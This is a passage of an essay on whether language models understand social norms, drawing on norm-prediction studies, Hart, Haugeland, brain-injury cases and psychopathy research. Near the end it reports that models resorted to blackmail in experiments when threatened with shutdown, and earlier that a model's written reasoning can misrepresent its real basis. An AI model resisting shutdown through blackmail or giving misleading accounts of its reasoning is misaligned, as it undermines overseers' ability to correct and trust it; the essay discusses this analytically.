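The human answers also have limits. Some scenarios had only three raters, all the raters were American, and they were predicting reactions rather than reporting ones they had seen. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how strictly others enforce norms. If these raters did too, the models' even harsher predictions are further still from what really happens, and someone who asks a chatbot how the neighbours will take a late party may end up needlessly afraid of their reaction.

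Rai and colleagues go further and conclude that models lack the concept of a conditional preference, the idea that whether people enforce a norm depends on what they think others do and expect. The experiment doesn't establish that, because a model could have the concept and still be wrong about how often Americans speak up. To test for the concept, researchers would have to vary the expectations. For instance, they could tell a model that everyone in one library privately dislikes the silence but believes the others insist on it, then ask who would object if somebody talked.

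### Whether the reason does the work

In written cases, current models can follow and give explanations, and they can usually extend a familiar norm to a similar case. They are less reliable at giving the same verdict when the wording changes and at predicting when people will tolerate a breach. None of these tests can show whether the reason a model gives has anything to do with its verdict.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that the statistics of text often don't supply an understanding of social norms. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, and had other language models sort the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% among human adults.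 Some models also justified their choices with lofty principles but picked actions that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages.

The mismatch is hard to interpret, because a person can choose the same action for high-minded or self-interested reasons. Justifications and choices were still fairly closely associated across all the models. The lofty tone is unsurprising for dilemmas that philosophers have discussed for decades. Kasat and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what determined its answer.

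A norm that no corpus contains would make a better test. For example, a library might let bats live among its shelves because they eat the insects that damage the books, and ban bright lamps after dusk because light disturbs the bats. A model that uses this reason should also object to a camera flash in the evening, but not to a lamp in a month when the bats are away. If it explained the rule perfectly but still forbade the lamp in that month, its explanation would only imitate understanding.

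## Whether understanding requires caring about the norm

A model that gave the right answers about the library with the bats would know the rule, the reason for it, and when that reason no longer applies, but it presumably wouldn't mind if someone switched on a lamp. Some philosophers think a system with no stake in a practice can describe its norms but not understand them.

### Watching the traffic lights

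In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined an observer who records how people behave at a traffic light until he can predict that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. He treats the light as a sign of what cars will do, much as clouds are a sign of rain. With more records, he could also predict that other people will be hostile to a driver who doesn't stop. For the drivers, the red light is a reason to stop, and someone's failure to stop is a reason to criticise him. Hart called the drivers' point of view internal and the observer's external.

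Taking the internal point of view doesn't require strong feelings. Pomona College's *Hart's positivism*, a set of course notes, illustrates the difference between insiders and outsiders with guilt, which only insiders feel after breaking a rule. But Hart denied that people must feel anything in particular to accept a rule. They accept it if they use it as a standard, which means criticising those who break it and admitting that criticism is fair when they break it themselves. They may do this out of habit or self-interest.

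The American philosopher John Haugeland said the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn", a remark that *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces to a 1979 essay. Haugeland recalls in Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* that researchers at the time were mostly trying to build intelligence out of stored facts and a general ability to reason about them. His complaint doesn't depend on that design, so it applies equally to language models. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues that understanding is impossible without caring and the capacity to take responsibility. If so, developers couldn't build a system that understands and only then add caring.

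Applied to norms, the argument runs as follows:

1. A social norm gives the people who live under it a reason to act and to criticise one another.
2. To understand the norm, one has to grasp it as a reason of this kind, and predicting behaviour is not enough.
3. Nobody can grasp a norm in this way without caring about it.
4. A language model doesn't care about anything.
5. Therefore, a language model can't understand a social norm.

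Premise 4 is hard to test, since nobody agrees on what would show that a machine cares. Premise 3 is easier to test because it applies to people too, and it would be false if some people understand a norm they don't care about.

### A man who knew how to behave

The patient neurologists call E.V.R. was the comptroller of a home-building firm until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. He remained intelligent but lost his tact and judgement. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* reports that he went bankrupt and that his wife and friends abandoned him. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he also went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job, and could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

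In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether the patient EVR had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. They gave him problems about social situations, their likely consequences and moral dilemmas, and he performed normally. They concluded that his social knowledge was intact.

The case shows that a person can know how to behave and fail to do it, but it is weak evidence against premise 3. E.V.R. had trouble with decisions of every kind, even needing two hours to pick a restaurant, so he may have cared about treating people well and been unable to act on it.

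His knowledge may also have been less complete than it seemed. In 2005, *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with damage in the same region to 23 healthy volunteers on a test of social intelligence. The volunteers averaged 24.6 out of 37, and the ten patients with damage on both sides averaged 17.8. The patients had trouble matching drawings of people expressing the same emotion and choosing the missing panel of a cartoon about a social encounter, two tasks that Saver and Damasio hadn't given E.V.R. They did about as well as the volunteers at judging what a remark would mean in different situations, and at predicting what would happen next in a cartoon, which E.V.R. had also managed.

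So these patients did well when the social meaning was expressed in words and badly when they had to read it from faces and postures. Language models have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses. A later review, *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, still concludes that such injuries leave people's knowledge of norms and conventions intact.

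Injuries in infancy seem to do more harm. Two adults whose frontal lobes were damaged before 16 months of age had behaved badly since childhood and showed no remorse. Unlike E.V.R., they did poorly when asked about social situations, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Two cases can't establish much, but people may need normal reactions to praise and blame to learn norms, even if they can later lose those reactions and keep what they learned. This wouldn't show that a language model has failed to learn norms, because it learns them in a different way.

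### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths provide a more direct test of premise 3, because the diagnosis includes a lack of remorse and concern for others. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010), whose title states its conclusion, compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man answered "Would you do it?" for 21 dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

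All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance, for example by flipping a switch, than by physical contact. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they said yes. They also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

The study was too small to show that the groups were the same. With 14 psychopaths and 35 healthy men, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The dilemmas are also a strange test of knowledge, since people disagree about the right answers.

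The question "Would you do it?" may not measure moral judgement. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students both whether they would sacrifice one person to save several and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. We would expect this if people can share a moral judgement without being motivated by it. But it makes the Dutch result harder to explain, since the psychopaths there were asked a "would you" question and their answers still resembled everyone else's. Tassy and colleagues say the Dutch researchers asked for a judgement, but this contradicts the wording that Cima and colleagues report.

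Larger bodies of evidence suggest that psychopathy does affect moral judgement. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a small but statistically significant relationship. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports a stronger relationship, with a correlation of −0.45 between psychopathic traits and how much people's answers to dilemmas depended on whether a moral norm applied. Most of these participants were ordinary volunteers, not offenders.

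*Beyond Trolleyology* also describes an experiment that separated people's own standards from their knowledge of society's. Some participants said whether they found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. In both groups, people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms. They seemed to care less about the norms and also to know less about what society accepts.

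Psychopaths are therefore not a clear example of perfect knowledge without concern. Caring probably helps people learn what others consider wrong, if only because those who care pay more attention. But premise 3 is that caring is necessary, and people who care very little still know a great deal about right and wrong.

### Predicting what others would say

Several studies have tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions. Most people think hitting a waiter is wrong even if no rule forbids it, while wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is wrong only if a rule does. In early studies, imprisoned psychopaths tended to treat both kinds of act as wrong regardless of the rules. They may have been trying to look reformed. Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive by telling offenders that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asking them to pick those out.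 Psychopaths then did as well as other offenders.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that this changed the task from saying what one thinks is wrong to predicting what most people think is wrong. Levy says that prediction takes knowledge of how people use moral language, which someone can have without any moral knowledge. To know that hitting a waiter is wrong, a person has to believe it. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the offenders' scores, which makes sense if they were working out a pattern in other people's judgements.

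Levy's objection also applies to the study of 555 everyday scenes. The American participants said how appropriate they found each behaviour, while the models predicted what Americans would say on average. By Levy's standard, GPT-4.5's accuracy shows that it can track how Americans use the word "appropriate", but not that it finds anything inappropriate.

But a moral claim such as "Hitting a waiter is wrong" is about an act, while a claim about a social norm, such as "People here disapprove of pyjamas in restaurants", is about people's attitudes. Someone who loves wearing pyjamas to dinner can still know that the second claim is true. Levy's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a model has moral knowledge, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has knowledge of norms.

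### The anthropologist

Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist, whose own moral beliefs can differ from her beliefs about how a community uses moral words. In a similar example from the Pomona notes, an outsider studies a society that forbids saying "rooster" three times in the morning. She can say the word as often as she likes without feeling guilty.

Suppose she has lived there for ten years. She can tell a newcomer why his joke about poultry upset the baker, and predict whether "hen" would have been as bad. She knows who may scold a child for saying the word and who should pretend not to have heard. If understanding a norm is a set of abilities, she has them all, though she privately thinks the rule is silly. She isn't committed to the rule, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't understand it.

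Hart distinguished the man who merely records traffic from an observer who doesn't accept a group's rules but reports that its members do, and describes how they regard them. The Pomona notes add that such an observer has to understand what the internal point of view is like to tell which of the villagers' habits are obligations. She satisfies premise 2 without caring about the rule, so premise 3 is false as it stands.

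A defender can make the weaker claim that perhaps nobody can understand any norm without having cared about at least one. The anthropologist is not a counterexample, because she grew up under other norms and knows the shame of breaking one. She also wants the villagers' good opinion, and she acquired what Collins calls interactional expertise by living among them. No human case can refute the claim, because everyone grows up among norms and even a psychopath cares what happens to himself, but a language model might make it possible to test the claim for the first time.

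But the weaker premise also needs support. Its defender has to say what a system that had never cared about anything would get wrong. If it would get some judgement or explanation wrong, researchers can test for that, and caring matters only as a way of acquiring the ability. If it would get nothing wrong, the defender is using "understanding" to mean caring, and the argument assumes its conclusion.

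### What would count as taking part

A better answer, suggested by Haugeland's emphasis on responsibility, is that understanding a norm includes being answerable for getting it right. The view that norms exist only among people who hold one another to account supports this answer. *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice* (Baurmann 2009) attributes a version of that view to Hart, that a community has norms only if the internal point of view is widespread among its members. If every villager came to regard the rooster rule as the anthropologist does, they would soon stop scolding one another and the rule would disappear.

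This is a claim about what keeps a norm in existence. It doesn't imply that everyone who understands the norm must take part in it. Chess needs players, but people who don't play can still follow a game. The claim does raise the question of whether a language model could take part in a norm.

When a boy in the village says "rooster" for the third time and his grandmother scolds him, she treats him as someone who should have known better. He can admit his mistake, or protest that it is already past noon. He will probably remember the scolding tomorrow, and may scold his sister for the same thing. He wants his grandmother to think well of him, and he could lose her good opinion.

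When someone rebukes a chatbot for a rude answer, it can apologise or defend itself, and it will usually be more polite for the rest of the conversation. But unless it has memory across conversations, the correction won't affect the next one. The apology also proves little if the chatbot would have apologised just as readily for an answer that wasn't rude.

When raters prefer a polite answer to a curt one, post-training changes the model lastingly, and the change carries over to situations the raters never saw. But the preference usually comes with no explanation, and the model has no chance to reply that the user needed the curt answer. This makes post-training more of a mechanical adjustment than a reprimand to a child, who can be given a reason and can object. The difference isn't absolute, since people also pick up manners from frowns they barely notice.

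Correction would count as participation in Hart's sense only if the system recognised a rebuke as an appeal to a shared standard, accepted or contested it on that basis, and carried the result into later cases. The system would also need to apply the standard to others, and people would have to treat its complaints as ones they should answer. A household robot with a good memory might do its part, but it would not be a participant if the family ignored its objections.

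Hart's test doesn't require the robot to feel anything. Haugeland would presumably still ask whether anything was at stake for it. A 2023 essay in Epoché Magazine that draws on Haugeland's work suggests that people might eventually make computers give a damn. If that is right, premise 4 applies at most to present machines.

### Knowing a norm and following it

Whether or not caring is necessary for understanding, it affects what a system does. Häggström made this point in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (October 2025), which discusses the everyday-norms study. He admired the study but criticised a blog post by three of its authors, which he thought confused a model's knowledge of norms with its inclination to follow them. The study measured only the knowledge. Strimling and colleagues make a related distinction in their methods section, between predicting a group's average rating and having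 human-like social understanding.

People often break norms they know. Häggström has little doubt that the language models that resorted to blackmail in experiments when threatened with shutdown also "knew" they were violating social norms. He expects a superintelligent system to know social norms without being inclined to follow them, unless researchers first solve the problem of giving it the right aims.

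He quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Imperial China chose its officials partly by their essays on Confucian ethics. The exams selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, but didn't reliably produce ethical officials. A model's good answers about ethics could likewise be weak evidence of its motives.

The comparison is a reason to be wary of trusting such answers, but it also counts against premise 3. A cynical candidate could write a convincing essay only because he had a good grasp of Confucian ethics, including what a sincere Confucian would find shameful. His indifference was a reason not to make him a magistrate, but it didn't mean he had misunderstood the texts.
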